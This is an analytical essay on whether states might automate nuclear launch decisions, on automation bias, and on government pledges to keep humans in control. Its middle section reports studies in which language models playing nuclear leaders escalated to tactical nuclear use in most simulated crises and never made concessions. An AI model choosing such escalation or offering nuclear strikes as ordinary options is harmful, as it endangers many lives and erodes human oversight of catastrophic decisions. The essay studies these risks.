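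North Korea has several dozen warheads, and its leader has reason to fear assassination. A law it passed in 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't mention machines and could mean standing orders to officers. But it comes closest to a public commitment to retaliate without waiting for the leader, and it casts doubt on the idea that dictators never give up control of this decision.

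States under this pressure have other choices. They can hide weapons on submarines or mobile launchers, name successors or, as Britain does, give sealed orders to commanders. But a poor state may be unable to afford submarines, and a dictator who fears a coup may not trust any commander with sealed orders. Automation is most tempting for a government that has both problems. Even in the United States, two defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that shrinking warning times meant the country needed an automated response system based on AI. The government did not adopt their proposal.

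### When approval is only a formality

A state could formally leave launch authority with humans but lose most of the value of human control, as in Lin's example of a leader who only approves what software recommends. Shanahan warns that automation bias is likely to be strongest in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress.

A leader's approval of a launch is a formality unless it depends on whether the system's recommendation is right. Suppose a leader approves 95 per cent of a system's recommendations to launch, whether they are right or wrong. The leader would then prevent only one mistaken launch in 20, and would block the same share of correct ones. A leader who approved 95 per cent of the correct recommendations but only 10 per cent of the mistaken ones would prevent nine mistaken launches in ten.

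To act like the second leader, a person needs time, some information that did not come from the same software, and the freedom to say no. Petrov had little time but had the other two. Exercises could measure how often leaders and their advisers reject wrong recommendations, although participants may behave differently because they know the attack isn't real.

Singer is probably right that a leader is very unlikely to blindly follow a machine's advice against his own judgment. The harder case is a leader who has formed no judgment of his own, because everything he knows about the attack came from the machine a few minutes earlier.

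### Nuclear crises played by language models

The best-known evidence on how AI might use launch authority comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself.

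On every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only the side that had made the move.

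The paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21), and that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in the same share. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. News reports gave the 95 per cent figure for the use of nuclear weapons, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives it for threats.

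All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents turned less extreme orders from GPT-5.2 into full-scale attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Nuclear use looks more frequent when measured per game than per decision, because each game contains many decisions. The 21 games lasted 329 turns, or about 31 moves per game across both sides. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead. It gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, with real countries in the leading role and five options. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Actual use was much less common, and the highest rate was 1.9 per cent, for a Gemini model. If every move in a 31-move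 game carried that 1.9 per cent chance independently, about 45 per cent of games would still include at least one nuclear strike.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the study's design. The models in Payne's study had to win or lose, and some of their instructions said that an opportunity might not come again. Moves in a real crisis also depend on each other, since one strike makes another more likely. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such abstract games offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. Payne's study also had no human players for comparison, and newer models may behave differently.

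The most worrying result in Payne's study is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, and won three quarters of those games. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost to both rivals. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but a leader facing incoming missiles has a deadline too. A model that seemed restrained in ordinary tests could therefore be dangerous in the situation where a state might be tempted to use it. Jensen and colleagues also found that models were inconsistent. They asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of the crisis cases.

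These are strong reasons not to give such models launch authority, but they don't help much in predicting whether any government will. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and a leader who read his results would have one more reason not to. His results are more directly relevant to the use of models for advice, because a staff officer who asks a model for options in a crisis may get a list that includes a battlefield nuclear strike as if it were an ordinary step.

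### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The promises differ in what they cover and in legal force:

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
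| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | AI's effect on nuclear safeguards | Law, but only as a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | AI throughout nuclear command systems | Recommendation |

The British, French and American pledge is the broadest national commitment because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the launch order. Shanahan points out that it appears in a working paper for the UN and does not mention AI. The State Department put almost the same words into a draft declaration on responsible military AI, but the final version left out nuclear weapons.

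When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not settle how AI may be used in the rest of nuclear command, which the Jamestown Foundation considers a far more complex question. The statement also set up no inspections and is not legally binding on either country.

Section 1638 is the only item in the table that a legislature has enacted. It states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision, but it sets no penalty and blocks no spending. If it became law, the Senate committee's draft for 2027 would go further by prohibiting the Pentagon from letting AI decide on a launch.

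Russia's position is the vaguest among the large powers. It is one of the seven states that have endorsed human control in some form, but it did not join the 2022 pledge and it has kept Perimeter.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, asking nuclear-armed states to keep people in control of command systems that use AI. More than 110 states voted in favour, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The text covered the whole command system and not just the final order to launch. The American and Russian votes therefore show that both governments resist outside rules on the rest of that system, but not that they want machines to launch missiles.

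### Whether easy promises make a difference

Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. If so, the promise changed nothing. It also lacks most of what makes arms control meaningful, because it didn't require either side to give up a weapon and neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

But Soviet designers considered a fully automatic launch system, and Lowther and McGiffin wanted an American one. If a later government is tempted to automate the decision, an earlier promise to leave it to people can matter. An official ordered to automate part of the launch process can point to the promise, and members of Congress can ask why the policy has changed. A rival that discovered the change could also hold the government to its public promise.

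These drawbacks are modest, but they could be enough to deter a government that sees some advantage in automation without considering it vital. They won't stop a government that believes its survival depends on delegating the launch decision, and they make no difference to one that would never delegate it. They are also greater in the United States, where Congress and the press might find out, than in Russia or North Korea.

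A written rule is safer than a remark at a summit, because a new president can ignore a predecessor's remark without telling anyone. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security in June 2026, but repealing section 1638 would take a vote in Congress.

The promises do least to prevent human approval from becoming a formality. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions a person must oversee. A president who had two minutes to accept a machine's assessment would satisfy Biden and Xi's statement. The 2022 pledge might rule this out because it covers actions that inform a decision, but its three signatories have never said what a person would have to check.
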